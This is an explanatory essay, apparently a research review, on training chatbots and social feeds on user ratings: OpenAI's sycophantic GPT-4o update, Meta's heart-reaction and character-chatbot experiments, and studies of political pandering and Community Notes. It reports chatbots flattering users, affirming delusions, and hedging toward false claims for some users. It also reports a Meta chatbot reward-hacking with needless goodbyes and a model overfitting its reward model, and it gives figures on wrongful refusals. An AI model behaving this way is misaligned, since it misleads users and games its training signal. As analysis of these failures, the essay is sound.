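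OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried the update by hand and thought it felt off. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without raising it formally. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

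OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the chatbot's excessive enthusiasm, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

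That version, called GG, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded on X that more than one recent update had made ChatGPT annoyingly sycophantic, and GG was among them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing HH with GG would therefore understate how much GPT-4o had changed from its earlier versions.

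### How much OpenAI already relied on user preferences

In a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using thumbs ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years. But the company's first statement described such ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models. In April, OpenAI may have added a separate reward for them or given them more weight.

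Besides thumbs ratings, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed users these pairs millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but GPT-4o's popularity led engineers to keep relying on them.

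According to the same report, early versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. That would mean users liked the model more even though it was not much better at either. The report gives no scores, and the finding doesn't show that the model became less accurate.

### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as hallucination, deception and personality block a release even when A/B results were good. It also promised to rely more on hands-on testing, publish fuller release notes, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That should help when users later regret taking bad advice, but it helps less with false beliefs, since Claude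 users who had apparently adopted one still rated their conversations well.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. In the accompanying safety report, OpenAI reported significant progress in reducing both sycophancy and hallucination. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The two models differ in many ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of changing how OpenAI used ratings. For an update that October, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards for responding to people in distress.

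The commercial reasons for using people's reactions remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman, in a later memo, called for "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of LMArena. Edwin Chen had described this leaderboard pressure.

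In October 2026 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values and dropped most of its style rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Written rules are limited evidence of how a model behaves, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released HH.

### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta shows cause and effect more clearly, because they trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much hearts counted. They chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to be active in their second week, a link that was weaker for thumbs-ups.

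Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. Its average score closely predicted the change in hearts during live tests of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95.

Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. For each prompt in training, the model wrote four answers and learned from the best-scoring one. The researchers tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users and also scored it on fixed sets of prompts:

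| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The larger increase is much more certain than the smaller one, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

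The version that received 28% more hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness, although Han and colleagues write that the training maintained helpfulness and safety. They attribute the loss to a limited budget, since training more for hearts leaves less training for everything else. The effect resembles the weakened primary signal at OpenAI. Safety is also a problem because people seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. The researchers tried filtering such cases out of the training data, with little success.

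The goodbyes were a case of reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The version with the highest heart weight learned to use phrases like "Bye! Sending love!" in conversations that weren't over. When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

The word "bye" itself can explain little of the increase in hearts. If including it raised a message's chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, the additional goodbyes would add about 21 hearts per million messages, out of an increase of 280, so most of the gain must have come from broader changes. The researchers found that answers had a more positive tone and more exclamation marks, and that the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answers did not become noticeably longer.

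Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Testers of OpenAI's HH, by contrast, thought it did too much to keep people talking. Rewarding approval and rewarding engagement can therefore change a chatbot's behavior in different ways.

The finding most relevant to misinformation is that the reward model appeared to be poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though people sometimes gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone and style. If its scores were unrelated to truth, training on them would not directly favour false answers, but it would not protect against them when they are more comforting than the truth, as can happen when a worried user asks whether a mole is harmless.

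### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a longer project at Meta to develop the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, they produced fifteen versions in fifteen months, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

Trained annotators compared two replies and chose the more engaging one, and the main reward came from a model trained on these choices rather than on users' reactions. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to help choose training examples. Many of the prompts came from public conversations, and the team ran week-long A/B tests to measure whether each version engaged users better than the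 last. The project is therefore a better test of pursuing engagement than of learning directly from thumbs-ups.

The team measured both the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user engages at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engage at least once. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on their predecessors, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of these gains came from new features, so the totals don't measure the effect of training alone. Letting users request images, for example, raised breadth by 1.7%.

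Version 12 was the exception, with breadth barely changed at +0.05% and depth down 2.9%. Its win rate, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's, was 70.7% on prompts from public users. Successful versions had win rates between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testers, version 12's win rate was 43.7%, so the old version's replies scored higher more often.

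Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had overfitted, learning to produce replies that the reward model scored highly but that people did not find more engaging. The share of replies with emojis had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, but emojis alone can't explain the failure, because version 11 still raised depth by 18.2%. The team changed its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce emojis, and decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally near 60%. Version 14 later had the largest gain in breadth.

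Over the project, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share of preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. The share of user prompts that the model wrongly refused fell from over 20% to under 5%. An AI judge made many of these assessments. Meta regarded the changes as improvements, and less lecturing may well be an improvement in a fictional friend. None of the measures tracked how often the model agreed with a user who was wrong.

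### Losses on knowledge and mathematics

Before the launch, Nie and colleagues compared version 7 with the Llama model it came from on standard tests. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Llama 70B | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 79.5% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 46.7% | 39.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
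| MBPP (programming) | 86.0% | 66.6% |

The fall on MMLU means that wrong answers rose from 16.4% to 20.5%, an increase of a quarter. This is the closest any of the three accounts comes to showing a loss of accuracy. Public users' reactions can't have caused the fall, because version 7 came before the public launch. Further training on any narrow kind of conversation can erode other skills, and a model that learns to chat in replies of 50 to 65 tokens (word fragments) may be less likely to work through a problem.

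The losses also did not grow steadily. Between versions 2 and 7, most scores stayed about the same or improved, although programming on MBPP declined. This is some evidence against the idea that every round of engagement training reduces a model's knowledge. The team's account of benchmark progress stops at version 7, so it does not cover the eight versions trained on conversations with the public.

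Nie and colleagues found a sign that preference data goes out of date quickly. A reward model trained on annotators' live chats up to late September 2024 picked the preferred reply 60.8% of the time on the latest batch it had trained on, but only 50.3% of the time on October's new batch, no better than chance. After retraining, its accuracy rose to 64.4%. A developer who keeps optimising against an old reward model may therefore be training for preferences that no longer apply.

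### Why Meta did not train directly on thumbs-ups

At first, predicted thumbs-ups looked like a good reward. They usually agreed with the annotators about which version was better. But Nie and colleagues judged them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question and waited for the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions.
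- Thumbs-ups tended to come at the end of a conversation, where people exchange thanks and compliments. The predictor learned to reward flattery, as the team believed had happened with ChatGPT.
- Some activities drew a higher ratio of positive to negative ratings than others. The predictor could score well by recognising a romantic role-play, say, without judging the quality of the reply.
- A user's good mood earlier in the conversation affected the prediction, even when the latest reply was poor.

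Each of these problems can occur even if users don't prefer falsehood. The goodbyes that Han and colleagues reported closely fit the second reason. After version 12 failed, the team used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies for training, where they could do less damage.

A behaviour can become more common during training even when the reward model can't reward it directly. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, yet the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the conversations used as prompts, because language models tend to copy the style of earlier turns. Agreement with users could presumably grow in a similar way if the earlier turns were full of it, though the team tested only emojis.

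### Whether false claims became more common

A chatbot can become more sycophantic while giving fewer false answers. Suppose users state a false belief in 5% of their messages, and an update raises the chance that the chatbot agrees from 30% to 60%. That adds false answers to 1.5% of all messages. If newer training data removes errors from another 2%, the chatbot becomes much more sycophantic but slightly more accurate overall. HH included fresher data, so a rise in flattery can't tell us how many false claims it made.

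OpenAI may have had relevant figures, since its account mentions evaluations of hallucination and deception. It used these mainly to track progress, not to block releases, and published no results from them for HH or GG.

ChatGPT told some users falsehoods during this period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases are serious evidence that a flattering chatbot can mislead people, but they do not show how often this happens. HH was available for only a few days, so most of the cases probably involved other versions.

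Meta's accounts are no better on this point. Han and colleagues recommend checking factuality separately before releasing a model trained on hearts, but they report no factuality score. The drop in helpfulness might reflect more errors, or only replies that annotators would have found less useful. For the character chatbots, even defining a false claim is difficult. A character who claims to have fought at Waterloo is playing a part, but the same character might give a user wrong information about a medicine.

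Nie and colleagues also warn that their way of collecting preferences may not suit factual questions. Annotators often disagreed about which reply was more engaging, but the reward model could still learn from their noisy choices. The researchers suggest that tasks requiring factual precision may need closer agreement between annotators.

### Who noticed, and how soon

Version 12's failure showed up in Meta's ordinary A/B test within a week, because people used the product less. Engineers could have seen a warning in the uneven win rates without testing on users, but they set a limit only after the failure.

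The other two failures improved the numbers the companies were watching. Han and colleagues found the needless goodbyes by reading the chatbot's answers, while the count of hearts was rising. They say this kind of manual inspection doesn't scale. They don't say when they found the goodbyes, so it's unclear how long users had been receiving them.

OpenAI's hands-on testers sensed the problem before release, and the public made it obvious within two days. The flattery was extreme enough to recognise easily, especially when thousands of people could compare screenshots. A plausible falsehood tailored to one user would have been harder to spot.

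OpenAI took months to address the subtler problem. In March 2025, before HH existed, Altman and other OpenAI leaders began receiving emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Many of the people who might have reported the problem thought the chatbot was working wonderfully. The company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. OpenAI did not replace the default model with one that pushed back against delusions until August.

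## Whether assistants pull people toward expert opinion or toward their own views

When people ask a chatbot a political question without revealing anything about themselves, its answer is usually moderate and fairly close to expert opinion, as the optimists expect. But if the chatbot has information about the user's beliefs, its answers tend to shift toward them, though often only slightly.

Both tendencies can exist at once, because a chatbot can lean toward each user's views and still be less extreme than most users. Neither tendency shows what training on ratings does, since the researchers mostly tested finished products.

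### Burn-Murdoch's test

Hvylya reports that Burn-Murdoch took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans' political views, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with simulated users. Half the users had no stated politics, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He matched users with chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

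Burn-Murdoch calculated how far each user would move instead of observing it. According to the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), he averaged the user's first position with the chatbot's reply, giving them weights of 80% and 20%:

new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Burn-Murdoch reports that Grok nudged most people toward the centre-right but pulled hardline conservatives back toward the centre. This is roughly what would happen if, on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), a chatbot's answers sat at 60 and moved a conservative from 95 to 88 and a liberal from 30 to 36. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged most people slightly left but pulled the far left toward the centre. On average, hardliners on both sides became more moderate even when the chatbot knew their politics.

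The chatbots also almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism. People who post on social media hold such beliefs more often than the general public does. This part of the analysis bears most directly on misinformation, but it compares chatbots with people who post, not with what a feed shows its readers. It therefore fits Dan Williams's complaint about open publishing better than the complaint about engagement ranking.

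### What the critics dispute

Burn-Murdoch justifies the 20% weight by citing a study of AI persuasion in *Science*. Rosen-Birch replies that the chatbots in that study had instructions to persuade people, and its results don't support a uniform 20% shift in ordinary conversations. He adds that nobody has shown that arguments between language models are a good guide to how people change their minds.

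The choice of weight affects how far users move, but not in which direction. A bigger problem is that the formula assumes everyone moves toward the chatbot's answer. The formula would show moderation even if the chatbot flattered an extremist, as long as it didn't fully agree with them. For example, a user at 95 who hears an answer at 85 moves to 93. The formula also misses anyone who keeps the same opinion but becomes surer of it, as people did after a flattering chatbot took their side in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

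Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. That is only partly fair, since Burn-Murdoch did test chatbots that knew their users' politics. But he reported averages, which can hide a minority of users whose chatbots agree with them.

From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on a political blog, questions the scale. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky, the blogger concluded that the survey data accentuated differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that its far-left position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the "extreme" views that chatbots moderate are ordinary party positions. The blogger also suspects that chatbots pull people slightly toward the median opinion, and that Burn-Murdoch mistakes this for a pull toward objective reality.

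Even a chatbot that moves people toward expert opinion may use false claims to do it. The London School of Economics reports that the most persuasive arguments in the *Science* study were packed with facts and evidence, but that arguments tended to be less accurate the more information they contained.

Some evidence from real people is more reassuring. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that about one in eight voters turned to chatbots for answers around the 2024 general election. It also found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues became more knowledgeable, by about as much as those who used a search engine. This is evidence against the fear that chatbots generally misinform people, but it doesn't show that they do better than search engines, and the study didn't compare them with social media.

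### When the chatbot knows who is asking

Matthews qualifies the claim that chatbots bring people together. He says they behave much the same for everyone "until you prompt them or give them context". He expects questions asked with little context to matter more for society, because few people customise a chatbot heavily. But he allows that delusional spirals may be easier to produce, and more common, than he thinks.

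Many chatbots now supply context automatically, from a summary of past conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested what such summaries do. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted how often each model failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong:

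| Model | Rate without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

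For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was based on. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the profile's contents.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a smaller average effect across 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement from particular fictional people, and labelled whether agreement would be appropriate. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the matching person before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the user and the message.

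Length alone did not produce this effect. About 32,000 tokens of unrelated mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points, while conversations with a fictional person raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a similar result by Prasad from 80,433 trials, where the length of the earlier conversation mattered much less than whether it leaned toward agreement or correction.

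These findings weaken Matthews's hope that the problem arises only after a user has supplied a lot of context, since one paragraph can be enough. But the results for GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that the effect is avoidable.

An assistant's political answers can shift toward a user's views without the user stating them. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, and students rated how closely the explanations matched their own politics. Access to a student's conversations did not significantly change the ratings on its own, but they were roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points higher on a four-point scale where the model could infer the student's politics from those conversations. An explanation can lean left or right without containing a false claim.

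### The same question after different conversations

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, put identical factual questions to ChatGPT-4o and Grok after different conversations. They had a DeepSeek model play five political characters, from the far left to the far right, who argued about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology. At the end of each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot several questions, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. The table shows how often the answer was a clear "no":

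| Question | Chatbot | After talking to a liberal | After talking to an extreme conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did many illegal immigrants vote in 2020? | ChatGPT | Over 85% | 60–70% |
| Did many illegal immigrants vote in 2020? | Grok | About 75% | About 65% |
| Do vaccines do more harm than good? | ChatGPT | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Do vaccines do more harm than good? | Grok | Over 90% | About 85–90% in two of three tones of conversation |

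The other answers about voting were mostly hedged rather than false. A chatbot might acknowledge "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence, or write that there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud. Bisbee and colleagues think chatbots adapt their answers when a question leaves room for hedging, but keep to the consensus when hedging would look like medical misinformation. They also treat their estimates as an upper bound, because the characters they used expressed political views more clearly than most real users do.

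The abstract of *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. This is weaker evidence of misinformation than it may seem, because many of the views were opinions, such as that immigration should be legal and orderly, and a chatbot can agree with them without saying anything untrue.

Burn-Murdoch's formula helps to show how chatbots can tell people different things and still bring them closer together. Take two users at 10 and 95, who start 85 points apart:

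| Chatbot's answers | Users' new positions | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to both users | 20 and 88 | 68 |
| 45 to the first, 70 to the second | 17 and 90 | 73 |
| 10 to the first, 95 to the second | 10 and 95 | 85 |

In the second case, the chatbot panders to both users, but they still end up closer together than they began. Sycophancy eliminates the convergence only when the chatbot fully adopts each user's position. So evidence that answers differ between users doesn't refute Burn-Murdoch, although it implies weaker convergence than if everyone got the same answer.

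### Choosing posts instead of answering questions

A commenter on Language Log called Burn-Murdoch's comparison of social media with AI "apples and oranges", but the two are becoming harder to separate because platforms have started using language models to rank posts. By November 2025, Grok was ranking both of X's main feeds, and Bluesky has since launched a tool that uses Claude to build custom feeds.

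Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, tested how such models choose posts. They gave GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash random sets of 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the best ten. They used six prompts, ranging from "Rank these posts" to requests for engaging or informative posts. They ran 100 trials of each combination of model, platform and prompt, so the models picked 54,000 posts from 540,000, counting repeats.

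Pagan and colleagues used an automated classifier to score every post for polarisation from 0 to 1. The chosen posts scored higher than the full set on all three platforms, by an average of 0.20 on X, 0.10 on Reddit and 0.09 on Bluesky. Prompts asking for informative posts still raised the score by 0.15, and prompts that only asked for a ranking raised it by 0.21, more than prompts asking for engaging posts did. Pagan and colleagues call the increase universal, but their detailed results show a few small decreases on X when the prompt asked for popular posts or ones of general interest.

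Part of the increase may reflect a preference for news. Under the bare instruction, the share of posts about news and social concerns rose by 35 percentage points on X, while the share about daily life fell by 24. A model that favours news over daily life will probably choose more polarised posts, even if it does not select for conflict.

The audit measured which posts models select and did not test what they assert. A model might give a balanced summary when asked about immigration, but choose ten angry posts on the subject when asked to fill a feed. Pagan and colleagues make this point themselves, and cite Burn-Murdoch's finding as compatible with theirs. They did not check whether the chosen posts were true. They compared the models' choices with a random selection, so the audit can't show whether a language model would polarise a feed more than an ordinary engagement ranking does.

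### Pooled and personalised errors

A chatbot can make a mistake whoever is asking (a pooled error) or only for users who seem likely to welcome it (a personalised error). Training on ratings could produce pooled errors if raters share a misconception, and personalised errors if they reward agreement with their own beliefs.

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot about the same ten false rumours, and 200 of them believe each rumour beforehand. One chatbot confirms a single rumour to everybody and corrects the other nine. Another corrects everyone who doubts a rumour or expresses no view, but confirms each rumour to half of its believers. Both give 1,000 wrong answers out of 10,000:

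| | Pooled error | Personalised error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to people who already believed the rumour | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong answers to people who did not | 800 | 0 |
| Rumours that a test with bare questions would catch | 1 | 0 |

A pooled error gives everyone the same false answer. It spreads the falsehood to people who did not believe it, but anyone who checks the answer can find the error. Personalised errors match what each user already believes, so they mislead only people who were already wrong and leave them in disagreement with their neighbours.

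If people adopt whatever the chatbot tells them, the first chatbot produces complete agreement on all ten rumours, including the one it gets wrong. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, and so is political moderation. From Arse to Elbow gives the example of climate change, where journalists seeking balance undermined the expert consensus by giving airtime to lobbyists and sceptics. Expert opinion is usually a better guide than the political centre, but experts can also be wrong, and Roper warns that language models don't always express the expert consensus accurately.

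### What convergence can't show about ratings

Even if chatbots guide people toward accurate beliefs, training on user ratings may not be the reason. The original training text, direct rewards for correct answers and the commercial pressures that Dan Williams describes can all push a model toward expert opinion, and training on ratings could weaken their combined effect without reversing it. If a chatbot endorsed the claim that vaccines cause autism in 0.1% of answers before this training and 0.5% afterwards, Burn-Murdoch could still truthfully report that it almost never agreed with the claim, even though the training had made the error five times as common.

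Sycophancy toward users with a profile doesn't prove that ratings cause it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three datasets of human preferences. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard later renamed LMArena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right, so part of the apparent preference for flattery is approval of correct answers.

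The datasets differed most when users' claims were invalid. On invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy training on each would produce.

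The researchers trained versions of a small Llama model using an AI judge instead of human raters. They chose 20 values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and another model wrote the judge's scoring rules for them. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show their opposites. This modest difference arose without any human approving answers during training.

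## Whether the same repairs work in both systems

If a repair reduces falsehood in both feeds and chatbots for the same reason, the two systems probably share the fault it corrects. The best candidate for such a repair is to count approval only when it comes from groups that usually disagree. X uses this rule to choose corrections, and its engineers have trained a model on the resulting ratings. The rule stops rewarding content that pleases only one side, but it still rewards mistakes that both sides like.

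The other repairs are less similar than they seem. Changing how a system combines people's reactions does little to reduce false claims unless the system also has some information about which claims are false.

### Requiring more than a quick reaction

On X, enough predicted likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. Li and Gao propose a threshold gate to prevent this:

gated score = S × σ((S_slow − θ) / s)

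S is the usual weighted sum, and S_slow is the part that comes from replies and quote posts. The platform chooses the threshold θ and the steepness s. The function σ is close to 0 when S_slow is far below the threshold, 0.5 at the threshold, and close to 1 far above it.

Replies contribute 0.405 to the score of the council budget report in the earlier example, so with θ = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the gate multiplies the report's total score by 0.74, lowering it from 0.475 to 0.35. Replies contribute only 0.135 to the score of the false bankruptcy claim, so the gate multiplies its total by 0.16, lowering it from 0.485 to 0.08.

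In Li and Gao's simulation, a gate with θ = 1 cut low-credibility sites' share of exposure by a relative 5%, and one with θ = 2 cut it by a relative 8%. That exposure went to high-credibility sites. Expected engagement per view rose by 17% at θ = 1, because the ranker predicted more reactions to the posts that gained exposure.

The gate seems to have no downside partly because it changes so little at the top of the feed, where changes matter most. The top 10% of posts were the same with and without it, so a user who reads only those posts might notice no difference. The gate is also imprecise, cutting the scores of 63% of low-credibility posts by more than half but doing the same to 47% of high-credibility ones.

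A false claim that starts an argument gets through the gate easily because the replies count in its favor. The gate moved posts with misleading claims down slightly less than it did other posts. Li and Gao tried two stronger scoring rules that combined reactions differently, but neither solved the problem. They concluded that predicted reactions carry little information about whether a claim is true.

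Meta's character chatbots have a similar safeguard. After version 12 failed, Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose replies for training, not as a reward in reinforcement learning.

Meta's rule limits how hard training pushes toward predicted thumbs-ups, whereas Li and Gao's gate changes what counts as evidence of quality. Selecting from a handful of replies can make flattery at most a few times as common in each round, but reinforcement learning could keep moving the model toward whatever the thumbs-up predictor scored highly.

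Later versions raised engagement again, so the restriction had no obvious commercial cost. But the team also changed its annotation guidelines and capped its win rates, so we can't tell from the recovery what the restriction achieved. The main reward still came from annotators who picked the more engaging reply, and a charming but false reply could please both them and the users.

A closer copy of the gate would count a thumbs-up only if the answer also passed an accuracy check. That could work better than the gate on X, because a count of replies doesn't directly measure accuracy.

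### Counting agreement across opposed groups

Community Notes lets volunteers on X write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. The public sees a note only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and i_u is how much more or less readily this rater does so. The rater's viewpoint is f_u, and the viewpoint the note appeals to is f_n. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and this score determines whether the note appears.

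Suppose left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, and ignore differences in how readily people approve. Note A is helpful to 90% of the left and 10% of the right, while note B is helpful to 65% of each:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall approval if 80% of raters lean left | 74% | 65% |
| Viewpoint to which the note appeals (f_n) | −0.4 | 0 |
| Appeal regardless of viewpoint (i_n) | 0.50 | 0.65 |

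A simple vote picks A, but the formula attributes much of A's approval to shared politics and picks B.

The published notes seem to be accurate and effective. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. It also cites one estimate that a note cuts later reposts by 46% and another that it cuts the spread of a misleading post by 62%. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, but other researchers made these estimates.

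Requiring agreement between the two sides reduces coverage, because a post gets no correction when they can't agree. A note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, and among human-written notes that get that many ratings or receive a verdict, only about 10% are rated helpful enough to show.

These results are about attaching corrections to posts, which is a different task from ranking posts. In Burton and colleagues' experiment, a bridging-based feed produced less agreement than a plain engagement feed.

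Li, De and colleagues propose training language models with the same formula, which they call "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a new note, calculate the note's expected i_n from those ratings, and use that as the reward. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citations, but citations measure popularity and needn't reflect agreement between opposed groups.

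*Supernotes* (2024) describes a version that needs no further training of the language model that writes the notes. It uses best-of-N sampling with cross-group approval as the reward. The model drafts many notes, a simulated jury of raters scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

X now uses this kind of feedback to train models for its Community Writer. One version of Grok is trained on Community Notes data, and a second is trained to predict whether a note will be rated helpful and rejects weak drafts. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached the public, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings.

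Those figures show that an AI system can win approval from both sides on a large scale, but not how much the training contributed, because the system also picks posts likely to earn a published note and deletes notes that are doing badly. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they made only limited comparisons between writing techniques, and they didn't measure whether training on ratings made the notes more accurate.

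A simpler system also did well. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a note writer from prompts, web searches and quality filters, and ran it on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written ones, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters, but about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Approval across groups can therefore rise while one group's approval barely changes.

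Li and Bakker measured how helpful people found the notes, but did not separately check their accuracy. Li, De and colleagues warn that a model trained on such ratings could learn "helpfulness hacking", writing notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They also expect the model to settle on a bland, inoffensive style, and suggest rewarding novelty as well as helpfulness.

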